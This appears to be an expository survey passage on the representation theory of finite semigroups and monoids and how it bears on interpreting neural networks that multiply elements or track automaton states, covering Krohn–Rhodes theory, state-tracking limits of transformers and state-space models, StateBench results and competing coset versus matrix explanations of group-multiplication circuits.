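The diagonal entries k and 1 are the two irreducible representations, and the bit is above the diagonal. Almeida and colleagues prove that upper triangular matrices can also represent any finite semigroup whose irreducible representations over the complex numbers all have dimension 1, with a different matrix for each element. These semigroups include all finite commutative semigroups and all finite semigroups of idempotents.

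The entries of the 2 × 2 matrices also give an exact readout, in which "keep" scores k, "write 1" scores b, and "write 0" scores 1 − k − b. But GCR's readout cannot produce these scores. It multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix of some element z and takes the trace, which gives the character of abz. The character of any representation is a sum of irreducible characters, so it has the same value on merging elements.

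To extract b, the readout can instead multiply by (0 0; 1 0) before taking the trace. This matrix has a non-zero entry below the diagonal, where the matrices of all three operations have a zero, so no combination of them equals it. For the 2 × 2 matrices modulo 2, no single element could supply the weights the readout needed either, but a combination of elements could.

### Moduli with repeated prime factors

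Modulo 4, the three irreducible representations are:

| Character | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is x odd? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 for 1, −1 for 3, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The columns for 0 and 2 are identical, so these two numbers merge.

Irreducible representations merge each element s of a finite commutative semigroup with exactly one element that belongs to a group. This element is es, where e is the idempotent power of s. Every character has the same value at s and es, because a character that is non-zero at s equals 1 at e, and one that is zero at s is also zero at es. Under the rules of the Rhodes radical, different group elements do not merge. The number of irreducible representations therefore equals the number of elements that belong to groups.

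The Chinese remainder theorem turns this into a rule for multiplication modulo n. Two numbers merge exactly when, for each prime power pᵏ in the factorization of n, they have the same remainder modulo pᵏ or are both multiples of p. Modulo 8, for example, 0, 2, 4 and 6 all merge.

Modulo 12 = 4 · 3, the groups are {1, 5, 7, 11}, {3, 9}, {4, 8} and {0}. They contain nine numbers, so there are nine irreducible representations for the 12 numbers. The other three numbers, 2, 6 and 10, merge with 8, 0 and 4:

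| Merging numbers | Remainders modulo 4 | Remainder modulo 3 | Products equal to the first | Products equal to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 and 10 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 0 and 6 | 0 and 2 | 0 | 40 | 20 |

A network that uses only irreducible representations does best by always choosing the more common number in each pair. Even then, it gets 36 of the 144 products wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. Higher accuracy on the full table would show that the network uses something besides these representations.

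One extra kind of feature removes the problem. Let u(x) be 1 if x is odd and 0 if it is even, and let t(x) be 1 if x leaves remainder 2 modulo 4 and 0 otherwise. A product leaves remainder 2 exactly when one factor does and the other is odd, so

t(ab) = u(a)t(b) + t(a)u(b).

This rule has the same form as the product rule in calculus. It also gives the top-right entry when two matrices of the form (u t; 0 u) are multiplied. Multiplying t by each of the three characters modulo 3 gives three new features. Any function on the 12 numbers is a linear combination of these features and the nine characters.

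A network could also solve the problem without these matrices. It could store how many times 2 divides each number, up to a cap of 2, and add the counts with the same cap. For 2 and 6, the counts are 1 and 1, so the product has a count of 2 and is a multiple of 4. The irreducible representations of this capped addition only distinguish zero from nonzero counts, but a network can compute it with ordinary addition and a ReLU.

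Capped addition and the flip-flop are among the semigroups that contain only one-element groups and whose regular J-classes are closed under multiplication. All the irreducible representations of such a semigroup are yes-or-no tests. Ganyushkin and colleagues note that their argument for semigroups of idempotents also covers these semigroups.

### Nearly all semigroups of a given size

A semigroup is 3-nilpotent if it has a zero element, every product of three elements is zero, and some product of two is not. The numbers 0, 2 and 4 under multiplication modulo 8 are an example, since 2 · 2 = 4 but 2 · 2 · 2 = 0.

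The Clifford–Munn–Ponizovskii theorem gives almost no information about 3-nilpotent semigroups, in which every product of three elements is 0. If e is an idempotent, then e = eee = 0, so zero is the only idempotent. The only regular J-class is therefore {0}, and its group has one element. The only irreducible representation sends every element to 1, so it cannot distinguish any of them. If the semigroup has n elements, the radical of its algebra has dimension n − 1.

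*The number of nilpotent semigroups of degree 3* (Distler and Mitchell, 2012) derives exact formulas for the number of 3-nilpotent semigroups. In the table, semigroups that differ only in the names of their elements or the order of multiplication count as the same. The total for ten elements is from an earlier computer count quoted in *A Hybrid Framework for Healing Semigroups with Machine Learning* (Sirikonda and van de Kreeke, 2025).

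| Elements | All semigroups | 3-nilpotent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,160 | 84 | 7.2% |
| 6 | 15,973 | 2,660 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 836,021 | 609,797 | 72.9% |
| 8 | 1,843,120,128 | 1,831,687,022 | 99.38% |
| 9 | 52,989,400,714,478 | 52,966,239,062,973 | 99.956% |
| 10 | 12,418,001,077,381,302,684 | 12,417,282,095,522,918,811 | 99.994% |

*The number of semigroups of order n* (Kleitman, Rothschild and Spencer, 1976) states as a theorem that the share approaches 100% as the size grows. According to *Semirigidity and the enumeration of nilpotent semigroups of index three* (Dolinka, FitzGerald and Mitchell, 2024), later mathematicians consider its proof incomplete, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. The statement is therefore a conjecture, though the counts strongly support it.

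These semigroups are so numerous because associativity hardly constrains them. To build one, Distler and Mitchell divide the elements into two sets, A and B, and choose a zero in B. The product of two elements of A can be any element of B, and every other product is zero. Any product of three elements is zero, so the operation is associative however the products within A are chosen. The only other requirement is that at least one product is nonzero.

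With ten labelled elements, about 96% of the 3-nilpotent tables have seven elements in A and three in B. In these tables, the 49 products of two elements of A can be chosen almost freely from three values, and the other 51 products are zero. A network trained on part of such a table could learn the zeros, but neither it nor any other method would have a basis in the table alone for predicting an unseen product of two elements of A. So there is no general rule for these products that representation theory fails to capture.

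This freedom also limits attempts to repair damaged tables. Sirikonda and van de Kreeke used a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to find corrupted entries, partly by measuring how many associativity checks each entry passes. With 15% of the entries corrupted, their system produced associative tables in 95% of cases for tables with up to six elements and in 60% for tables with ten. But in a 3-nilpotent table, these checks cannot detect an error that changes a product of two elements of A to another element of B, because every check still passes.

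### Are learned tasks like random semigroups?

Researchers do not choose tasks for networks at random from all semigroups of a given size, and other ways of counting make nilpotent semigroups, in which all sufficiently long products are zero, rare instead of common. *Enumerating Transformation Semigroups* (East, Egri-Nagy and Mitchell, 2014) lists the semigroups of functions on up to four points, counting those that differ only in how the points are labelled as one. On three points, 4 of 282 are nilpotent. On four points, 23 of about 132 million are. East and colleagues caution that four values may be too few to establish a trend.

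The 3-nilpotent semigroups are also rare when semigroups are counted by their number of generators, the elements whose products give all the others. Dolinka and colleagues point out that for any fixed number of generators, there are infinitely many finite semigroups but only finitely many 3-nilpotent ones. For two labelled generators, their formula gives 51.

These two counts are closer to how tasks arise. A memory or a counter is a small set of states with a few basic operations, and those operations determine its multiplication table. Researchers also choose tasks with a rule that a network could learn from part of the table. The prevalence of 3-nilpotent semigroups is therefore a weak objection to using representation theory on networks. The flip-flop and multiplication modulo 12 are stronger objections, because both have simple rules that irreducible representations only partly capture.

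### Representations that do not split

The regular representation, in which elements act by multiplication, gives each element of a finite monoid a different matrix, because multiplying the identity by an element gives that element. For a monoid with n elements, the matrices are n × n. This representation is little more than a copy of the multiplication table, so smaller ones are more useful for describing a circuit.

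The building blocks are the indecomposable representations, which do not split into two smaller ones and include all the irreducible representations. Counting only representations that send the identity element to the identity matrix, the flip-flop has three: the two irreducible ones and the 2 × 2 representation that contains the bit. Multiplication modulo 4 has four, and multiplication modulo 12 has twelve, which are the nine characters and three 2 × 2 blocks. These lists are complete, so a researcher could look for each representation in a trained network.

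A quiver is a diagram with a dot for each irreducible representation and an arrow for each independent way to join two of them into a representation that doesn't split back into the two. The flip-flop's quiver has two dots and one arrow. The quiver for multiplication modulo 4 has three dots, one with a loop because "is x odd?" joins with a second copy of itself.

When a monoid's algebra acts on itself, it splits into indecomposable pieces, with one kind of piece for each irreducible representation. Each row of the Cartan matrix lists how many times each irreducible representation occurs in one kind of piece. If the algebra is semisimple, the Cartan matrix is the identity matrix.

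Charles computes Cartan matrices from a formula by Nicolas Thiéry that needs only the irreducible characters and some counting. If F(h, k) is the number of elements s with hsk = s, then

F(h, k) = Σ cᵢⱼ χᵢ(h) χⱼ(k), summed over all pairs of irreducible characters.

The numbers cᵢⱼ are the entries of the Cartan matrix. For the flip-flop, again with later operations on the left, the counts are:

| h | k | Elements s with hsk = s | F(h, k) |
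|---|---|---|---|
| write 0 | write 0 | write 0 | 1 |
| write 0 | keep | write 0 | 1 |
| keep | write 0 | write 0, write 1 | 2 |
| keep | keep | all three | 3 |

Let χ₁ be the character that always equals 1, and χ₂ the one that equals 1 only on "keep". The first row gives c₁₁ = 1. The second gives c₁₁ + c₁₂ = 1, so c₁₂ = 0. The third gives c₁₁ + c₂₁ = 2, so c₂₁ = 1. The last gives c₂₂ = 1. The non-zero entry off the diagonal, c₂₁, which we found without using matrices, shows the link between the two irreducible representations that lets a larger representation carry the bit.

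### Wild representation type

A Cartan matrix counts the irreducible pieces but does not determine how they fit together. Two commutative monoids with five elements each illustrate this. The first is addition capped at 4. The second has an identity, a zero and three other elements whose products with each other and with themselves are all zero. Both have two irreducible representations and the Cartan matrix (1 0; 0 4). But capped addition has exactly five indecomposable representations, while the second monoid has so many that mathematicians do not expect to classify them.

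To see why, choose any two square matrices M and N of the same size, and let I be the identity matrix of that size. Represent x, y and z by

x ↦ (0 I; 0 0), y ↦ (0 M; 0 0), z ↦ (0 N; 0 0).

Each entry in these matrices is a square block. Whatever M and N are, the product of any two of the matrices is zero, as the monoid requires. Another pair M′ and N′ gives the same representation, up to a change of coordinates, only if a single invertible matrix P satisfies both PMP⁻¹ = M′ and PNP⁻¹ = N′. A list of all representations of this monoid would therefore include a classification of all pairs of matrices up to a shared change of coordinates.

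A semigroup has wild representation type if classifying its representations would require solving this problem. Mathematicians regard the problem as intractable because solving it would also classify the representations of every finite-dimensional algebra.

Most 3-nilpotent semigroups are wild for the same reason. If A has at least three elements, three of them can serve as x, y and z, while every other element of the semigroup maps to the zero matrix. A typical ten-element semigroup therefore has a single irreducible representation and many larger ones that cannot be classified.

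Wildness also occurs in ordinary arithmetic. Multiplication modulo 900 = 4 · 9 · 25 has the following representations, for any choice of M and N:

| Number modulo 900 | Matrix |
|---|---|
| Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | identity |
| Divisible by 2 but not by 4, 3 or 5 | (0 I; 0 0) |
| Divisible by 3 but not by 9, 2 or 5 | (0 M; 0 0) |
| Divisible by 5 but not by 25, 2 or 3 | (0 N; 0 0) |
| Any other number | zero |

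Multiplying any two numbers from the three middle rows gives a number in the last row, so the products match. If only one prime factor of the modulus repeats, as with 12, the list of indecomposable representations is finite.

For interpretability, wildness mainly limits what researchers can predict before examining a network. They can still extract matrices from a network trained modulo 900 and check whether these multiply correctly, but the theory no longer gives them a complete list of possible blocks to look for.

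### Evidence from trained networks

Chen and colleagues do not study these cases, because all their moduli are square-free. They leave repeated prime factors to future work. They note that numbers with a power equal to zero, such as 2 modulo 4, prevent the problem from reducing to characters of local groups.

The carry in addition is the case with the most evidence so far. The irreducible representations of the flip-flop cannot provide the two-valued carry signal that Quirke and colleagues found, but the entry b above the diagonal can. This match is limited evidence, because any correct method of carrying must distinguish 0 from 1.

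Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau's networks learned another such case, the multiplication of upper triangular matrices modulo 5. Every irreducible representation merges the zero matrix with any matrix whose only non-zero entry is in the top right corner, so irreducible representations alone are unlikely to explain how the networks generalised. However, the researchers' main test of internal features used a different algebra, in which no two elements merge.

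## Does the decomposition describe networks that process sequences?

Most of the networks discussed so far multiply two elements, but a language model that follows a program has to track a state through many changes. Tracking a state is also multiplication, because each input of an automaton acts as a function on the states, which is an element of the automaton's transition monoid. The final state is the product of all the inputs' functions, applied to the starting state. For a one-bit memory, the product of "write 1", "keep", "write 0" and "keep" is "write 0", so the final bit is 0. Computer scientists call a sequence of elements a word, and finding its product is the monoid's word problem.

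Two theorems break a transition monoid into simpler parts. The Clifford–Munn–Ponizovskii theorem lists features that a network can compute in parallel, since each irreducible representation multiplies its own matrices independently. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem describes machines connected in series, where each machine's state affects what the next one does. Research on sequence models mostly uses Krohn–Rhodes theory.

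Words are read from left to right, so st means "first s, then t", as in the flip-flop table. Calculations without a named source are deduced from the definitions and the cited theorems.

### The Krohn–Rhodes theorem

Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite monoid M divides a wreath product of flip-flops and simple groups, where each simple group divides M. One monoid divides another if you can get the first from the second by taking a subset closed under multiplication and then merging some of its elements.

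A wreath product describes two machines in series. Nowak and colleagues define its elements as pairs (m, φ). The element m acts on the first machine, and φ chooses an operation of the second machine for each state of the first. If the machines are in states z₁ and z₂, the pair acts by

(z₁, z₂) ↦ (z₁ · m, z₂ · φ(z₁)).

The second machine's operation depends on the first machine's state just before the update. If φ were the same for every z₁, the machines would run independently.

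### One automaton, two decompositions

An automaton can store a bit with the operations "keep", "toggle", "write 0" and "write 1". Its series decomposition needs a counter and a flip-flop. The counter's value p switches between 0 and 1 at every toggle. The flip-flop stores a value r, and the bit is 1 when p and r differ. When the automaton writes a value to the bit, the flip-flop must store that value if p = 0 and the opposite value if p = 1.

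| Input | p | Operation on the flip-flop | r | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| toggle | 1 | keep | 0 | 1 |
| write 0 | 1 | write 1 | 1 | 0 |
| toggle | 0 | keep | 1 | 1 |
| write 0 | 0 | write 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input "write 0" occurs twice, but the flip-flop performs a different operation each time because p has changed between the two. The wreath product has 2 · 3² = 18 elements, many more than the four operations it simulates.

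The automaton has the three irreducible representations listed earlier: the constant 1, the test that is 0 for writes, and the sign. When they are used side by side, their products stay at 1, 0 and 0 after the first write, however the bit changes.

In a long sequence where all inputs keep occurring at random, the product eventually falls into the lowest J-class and stays there, and every irreducible representation with a higher apex maps it to zero. For example, a long product of random numbers modulo 165 is almost always 0. Features that help a network multiply two numbers may therefore be of little use when it multiplies a thousand.

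A representation that does not split can still track the bit x, using the rule x ↦ kx + c:

| Operation | k | c |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 |
| Toggle | −1 | 1 |
| Write 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write 1 | 0 | 1 |

The factor k is the sign representation, and c contains the information missing from the irreducible representations. Some recurrent networks update their memory by this kind of rule.

Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, uses Krohn–Rhodes theory to motivate an architecture that runs several small automata next to a transformer. Some preserve lengths, for counting, and others can reset their state. Their matrices form one block-diagonal matrix, so the automata run side by side and cannot control each other. A counter and a flip-flop running this way could not track the bit, because the flip-flop needs p as an input. One of Mohri's resettable automata could track it alone with two states,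 or the transformer's layers could connect the counter to the flip-flop.

### How many layers does a transformer need?

A transformer has far fewer layers than a long sequence has inputs, so it cannot use a separate layer for each state update. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proves that, for every finite automaton, a transformer can instead combine neighbouring inputs in pairs, like a carry-lookahead adder. The number of layers then grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

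For solvable automata, whose groups break down into commutative ones, the number of layers need not grow with sequence length. One layer can run a flip-flop by attending to the latest write, and another can count modulo n by adding up all the inputs. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem gives a way to connect these layers. In this construction, however, the number of layers depends on the number of states, and the network must become wider as sequences get longer.

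The smallest non-solvable group consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and logarithmic precision cannot track the running product of a sequence of these permutations unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, and most computer scientists believe they are different. In *Partial Answer of How Transformers Learn Automata*, Zhang (2025) proposes embedding states by irreducible representations and claims that constant depth is enough even for non-solvable groups. This claim conflicts with the lower bound, and Zhang reports no experiments.

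One-dimensional representations help explain why some automata need so few layers. A product of zeros and ones is 1 exactly when no factor is 0, and a product of rotations of the plane is a rotation by the total angle. Attention can compute both by counting. The product of larger matrices generally depends on their order, so counting is not enough to compute it.

### The effect of rounding

How a transformer rounds its numbers can change which monoids it can track. A monoid is aperiodic if every group inside it has only one element. It is R-trivial if two different elements never lead to each other by right multiplication, so later inputs can never undo a change. A write-once register is R-trivial because it ignores every write after the first. The flip-flop is aperiodic but not R-trivial, because "write 0" and "write 1" lead to each other.

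*A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) derives these classes from the arithmetic of attention. An attention head divides a weighted sum of values by the sum of the weights. When numbers are stored with a fixed number of bits, the sum of the weights can become so large that adding another weight no longer changes it. If the head then ignores the new value too, its memory can never return to an earlier state, and the network can track only R-trivial monoids. With ordinary rounding, the new value can still change the weighted sum, so a head can overwrite a stored bit. The network can then track only aperiodic monoids, so it still cannot count modulo any number greater than 1.

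These limits assume that the network has no positional embeddings (signals that mark each input's position) and adds from left to right. Networks reach the limits only if their layers can compute any function between finite sets. Since the overwriting relies on rounding, the result shows what is possible with this arithmetic but not what networks are likely to learn in training.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) studies an idealised transformer whose attention averages over the best-matching positions and whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Assuming TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, such transformers can track a monoid if and only if it is solvable.

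### Recurrent networks

A diagonal state-space model is a recurrent network that updates each number in its memory separately by the rule h ↦ λh + c, where the input determines λ and c. The same rule tracked the bit, so one number is enough for that automaton if λ can be 1, −1 or 0.

*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at finite precision, one layer of a complex-valued diagonal SSM can track a group if and only if the group is commutative. The proof first shows that numbers in the model's state that shrink, grow or drift don't help with tracking, which leaves only rotations in the complex plane. If two inputs rotate a number around different centres, some sequence of inputs shifts it by a fixed distance, and repeating that sequence makes it move without limit. All the rotations must therefore share a centre, and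 such rotations commute.

With k layers, the models can track exactly the groups that break down into commutative groups in k steps. Tracking the permutations of three objects takes two layers. The first layer stores a number that changes sign at every swap, and the second stores a complex number that rotates by multiples of 120°, in a direction that depends on the first layer's sign. GCR would use a 2 × 2 irreducible representation for this group, whereas the series construction needs only one complex number in each layer.

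Training did not produce this construction. Shakerinava and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 inputs. For permutations of three objects, none of their one- or two-layer state-space models generalised to longer sequences, but a one-layer ordinary recurrent network stayed above 90% accuracy at length 1,000. When training started close to the constructed solution, the state-space model learned it and worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training.

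Rounding matters for recurrent networks too. In their paper on recurrent models, Nowak and colleagues show that diagonal state-space models with non-negative multipliers cannot count modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic, although they can count modulo any even number with unsigned integers.

Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent architecture that stores a matrix instead of separate numbers. Each input can erase what the matrix holds in one direction and write a new value there, as in a flip-flop. A version that allows negative eigenvalues can also reflect the matrix, which can swap two stored values.

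The table lists the main results with their assumptions. All of them concern what some setting of the weights can do.

| Architecture | Assumptions | Monoids it can track |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary attention | Fixed precision, no positional embeddings, left-to-right sums | Aperiodic at most |
| The same, ignoring values with negligible weights | As above | R-trivial at most |
| Transformer, averaging hard attention | Logarithmic precision, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Exactly the solvable ones |
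| Diagonal state-space model with k layers | Finite precision, complex numbers, input functions of any form | Among groups, those that break down into commutative groups in k steps |
| Gated DeltaNet, non-negative eigenvalues | Fixed precision | All aperiodic ones and some others |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | Fixed precision | All finite ones |

### Counters instead of flip-flops

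Krohn–Rhodes theory does not predict where transformers generalise to longer inputs. Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers can do so on tasks that no finite monoid describes. But in 2023 experiments, Liu and colleagues found failures on the flip-flop, one of the theory's building blocks. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, replace the flip-flops and simple groups with counters.

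Their theory describes C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Earlier work had linked the tasks that C-RASP can express to those on which transformers generalise. For example, a program can decide whether a word has more a's than b's by adding 1 for each a, subtracting 1 for each b and checking whether the total is positive. The total has no upper limit, so the task needs the infinite monoid of integers under addition.

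Yang and colleagues prove that C-RASP can express exactly the tasks that such counters can perform in series, if each counter outputs only the results of a few fixed tests, such as whether its total is positive. Without this restriction, two counters in series could store any word as a binary number and perform any recognition task.

For finite automata, the building blocks are counters with limits. Such a counter starts at 0, goes up for each opening bracket and down for each closing bracket, and fails if it leaves the range from 0 to k. Given a finite monoid, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such counters are enough.

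These counters fit the representation theory of inverse monoids. Each bracket shifts the count by one where possible. For k = 1, the monoid consists of six of the seven partial permutations of two points, all except the swap. Its irreducible representations have dimensions 1, 2 and 1, whose squares add up to 6, the number of elements. The counter therefore has a complete Fourier transform, unlike the flip-flop.

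Connecting counters in series can remove this property. A write-once register that can store 0 or 1 belongs to C-RASP, but it has three elements and only two irreducible representations, both of dimension 1. Its multiplication is the flip-flop's with the order reversed. One-dimensional representations ignore order, so the register and the flip-flop have the same irreducible representations, although C-RASP includes only the register. Knowing the irreducible representations is therefore not enough to predict whether a transformer will generalise.

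The grid of a J-class contains more of the necessary information. Yang and colleagues prove that every finite monoid in C-RASP is aperiodic and has at most one idempotent in each row of its grids, though not every monoid that meets these conditions is in C-RASP. The flip-flop fails the row condition because its two writes share a row, whereas the register's two writes share a column. The non-zero entries of the sandwich matrix show these positions, but they can't be determined from its rank, which gives the dimension of the representation.

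The condition also explains why transformers generalise very differently on two similar tasks studied by Yang and colleagues, one with words made of the blocks ab and bbaa and the other with words made of ab and aabb. With ab and aabb, the automaton that checks the word is in different states after a and after aab, although a b finishes the block from either state. From either state, the letters ba lead to the first state and baab lead to the second. The automaton therefore contains a flip-flop, so this task is outside C-RASP. With ab and bbaa, neither letter merges two valid states, so no such flip-flop appears.

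Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 125 tasks. They trained small transformers without positional embeddings on words of up to 50 letters and tested them on words of up to 500. On tasks in C-RASP, the networks stayed near-perfect well beyond the training lengths. On other tasks, they usually failed soon after the words became longer than those in training. For each task, the researchers chose the network settings that worked best on the longest words and plotted the best successful run. The experiment supports C-RASP as a guide to what training can achieve, but an ordinary training run may do worse.

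### The StateBench results

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also introduces a benchmark called StateBench. Each problem assigns values to several variables and then changes them many times. The four levels of difficulty follow the Krohn–Rhodes building blocks:

| Level | Typical change | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a constant once | Write-once memory |
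| Aperiodic | Replace a value with a new one | Flip-flops |
| Solvable | Add a number to the current value | Modular counters |
| General | Swap two variables | Permutations |

The problems at the four levels have the same numbers of variables and have changes at the same positions. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the algebra from the effect of length.

The researchers trained 275-million-parameter models on sequences with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences with up to 64,000, or 250 times the training maximum. Gated DeltaNet generalised perfectly at the first three levels. On general problems, it learned the training lengths but generalised poorly beyond them. The version with negative eigenvalues worked only up to about ten times those lengths, and the other version failed as soon as sequences exceeded them.

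Transformers did worse. They learned the R-trivial and aperiodic problems at the training lengths, but not the general ones. Those without positional embeddings failed on any sequences longer than those in training, while those with rotary embeddings, a common way to encode positions, worked up to about ten times the training length.

The transformers' failure on R-trivial problems is hard to reconcile with the C-RASP theory, which predicts that they should generalise there. In these problems, every assignment repeats the variable's initial value, so the network only needs to find one of them. The transformers probably fail because they struggle to attend to the right place in a very long input, not because of the monoid. Yang and colleagues also tested much shorter words and selected their best networks, which may partly explain why their results differ.

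The benchmark tested pretrained models without special training on these problems. Two 7-billion-parameter models from the Olmo 3 family reached only about 90% accuracy on aperiodic problems, and all the open models performed at chance on general ones, where they chose among five answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to produce the final state themselves. They did well on R-trivial and aperiodic problems, but their accuracy on solvable and general ones fell to chance as inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

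The drop in scores from aperiodic to solvable problems suggests that groups are harder for frontier models than overwriting is. But the open models' scores also depended strongly on wording. A problem with the same monoid was much easier in the format of a familiar long-context test than as a series of changes to spreadsheet cells. Algebra is therefore only one of several causes of difficulty, and the scores do not show how a model finds its answers.

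### What circuits do trained networks use?

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* also trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, even for permutations of five objects. Accuracy fell on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual mixtures of inputs.

A possible reason comes from parity, the task of telling whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. The networks made more errors on sequences whose number of 1s had been rare in training, so they may have counted the 1s and memorised which counts are odd. The intermediate result in such a network would be a whole number, whereas a representation of the two-element group would only switch between 1 and −1. The network would therefore have learned to answer correctly without learning the automaton's algebra.

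The researchers could interpret only a few simple models. In the gridworld, some attention heads detected the last time the position had reached the left or right boundary, as in the researchers' theoretical construction. That construction uses the geometry of the line instead of a general Krohn–Rhodes cascade, and it needs only two layers, however many positions the gridworld has.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, some already pretrained on text, to multiply sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. To trace the computation, they changed the first permutation and then restored the original internal activity at the early positions, one layer at a time. If this brought back the original answer, those positions still carried information needed to compute it. They also trained linear classifiers, called probes,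 to read the current product from each layer.

The models learned one of two methods. Some combined stretches of the sequence that roughly doubled in length at each layer, as in the logarithmic shortcut. Others first computed the parity of the whole product, which is its sign representation, and then found the rest of the product by combining stretches. Models that used only the doubling method usually generalised better. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn that method, while Pythia models trained from scratch tended to compute parity first. GPT-2 models were about evenly split. Training a model on parity beforehand steered it towards the parity method.

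For three objects, the parity method arranged the six possible products as a triangular prism, with even permutations on one triangular face and odd permutations on the other. The edges between the faces paired each even permutation with an odd one. Any such pairing divides the group into cosets of a two-element subgroup, so each pair can correspond to one possible position of a single object. Parity and this position together identify the permutation.

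The prism therefore fits the sign representation together with one column of the two-dimensional irreducible representation, and it fits an explanation based on cosets equally well. It shows how the model stores a product near its last layers, but not how it multiplies two products. Computing parity first resembles the series construction for state-space models, but Li and colleagues leave open how the models combine the remaining information. They found that this part generalised poorly and differed between runs.

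Li and colleagues stress that the patterns they observed are necessary for the proposed algorithms but do not prove that the models use those algorithms. They also leave open whether language models use the same algorithms for situations described in ordinary text.

None of these studies tests for J-classes inside a large language model. Li and colleagues' tasks use groups, which have only one J-class, so they could not reveal differences between J-classes. StateBench includes operations without inverses but measures only the models' answers. Todd and colleagues' *In-Context Algebra* comes closer, but it does not identify how its small transformer completed semigroup products.

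## How could one tell whether a network really uses these representations?

Even for groups, two teams that trained the same kind of network to multiply permutations of five objects inferred different algorithms. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply matrices of irreducible representations, as in GCR. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* instead concludes that they sort permutations into cosets and reports no sign of matrix multiplication except for the one-dimensional sign representation.

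Below, calculations without a named source are deductions. The test plan in the second half is a proposal, not a published experiment.

### Cosets or representations?

A subgroup is a group inside a larger group, and multiplying all its elements by one fixed element of the larger group gives a coset. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects leave object 1 in place, and these form a subgroup. Multiplying this subgroup on one side gives five cosets, each containing the 24 permutations that send object 1 to a particular place. Multiplying on the other side groups the permutations into five cosets by which object they send to place 1.

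Stander and colleagues describe neurons that use cosets to test, for example, whether the product of two permutations sends object 1 to place 5. Such a neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5. The permutation that acts first contributes the value of the place where it sends object 1. The other permutation contributes minus the value of the place whose object it moves to place 5. If the two places are the same, the contributions cancel and the product sends object 1 to place 5. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative, and two ReLU neurons with opposite signs detect both cases. Together, the 25 tests of this kind identify the product.

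Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the weights, neurons and scores the matrix entries explain, while Stander and colleagues measured how much a neuron's input varies within cosets. Across 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six objects, over 99.2% of neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

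Some of this evidence fits both explanations. For the four-dimensional standard representation, the character of abc⁻¹ is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. So a network that counts shared cosets produces scores that match the character perfectly, even if it never multiplies matrices.

### One circuit behind both descriptions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the same neurons. Each neuron uses vectors from a small set that the matrices of a representation permute. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For vectors p and q from this set and a fixed vector w, a neuron computes

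ReLU( p · ρ(a)w − w · ρ(b)q ),

and the readout multiplies the result by −p · ρ(c)q for each candidate c.

Each part of this formula combines entries of one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. The part that depends on a is constant on cosets, because different permutations can move p to the same vector. Let p′ be the vector that ρ(a) moves to p, and let q′ = ρ(b)q. The neuron computes ReLU(w · (p′ − q′)), and its weight for the right answer is −p′ · q′. This weight is most negative when p′ = q′, but the neuron then outputs zero. The circuit therefore never applies its largest penalties to the right answer, but it applies some of them to every wrong answer.

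The number of vectors in a representation's set helps explain which representations networks learn. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each pair of vectors, so the standard representation, with five vectors, needs 25 neurons. Another four-dimensional representation needs at least 100 because its smallest set has ten vectors. Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned it less often than the standard one. The networks never learned the six-dimensional representation, which needs 400 neurons.

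Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using each to prove a lower bound on accuracy for 100 networks. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every product. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, often because some pairs of vectors were missing or w varied between neurons. The coset explanation never gave a useful bound. That is weak evidence against it, since they had to fill in details the explanation left open and assumed the worst case for each.

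They also showed that interventions can mislead. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation by altering their networks in several ways. Wu and colleagues repeated these changes on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that could help, yet the effects went in the same direction:

| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
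|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU by absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

These interventions show that the networks depend on the matching of two signals, but not that the signals encode cosets.

### Two groups with the same characters

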